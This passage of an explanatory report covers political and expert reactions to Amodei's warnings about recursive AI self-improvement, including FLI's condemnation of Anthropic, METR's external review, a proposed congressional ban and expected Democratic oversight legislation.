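Many people who share Amodei's fears were unimpressed. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). METR's report, the fullest outside look at any company's AI research so far, had come out less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic may have deserved the criticism, but a competitor deciding whether to let METR in could reasonably notice that the statement named the company that had done so. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's sequel by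 promoting the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had written, under the slogan "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

Others, including the OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional, thought the alarm itself was the problem. He agreed that people should stay in control of AI development and supported laws to ensure it. But AI has long helped to improve AI, and he worried that fear of recursive self-improvement would lead to policies that treated this ordinary practice as harmful.

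Federal legislation had largely stalled by the time Amodei published his proposals, but Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their leaders had joined calls for a bill, though the White House would probably be unenthusiastic.
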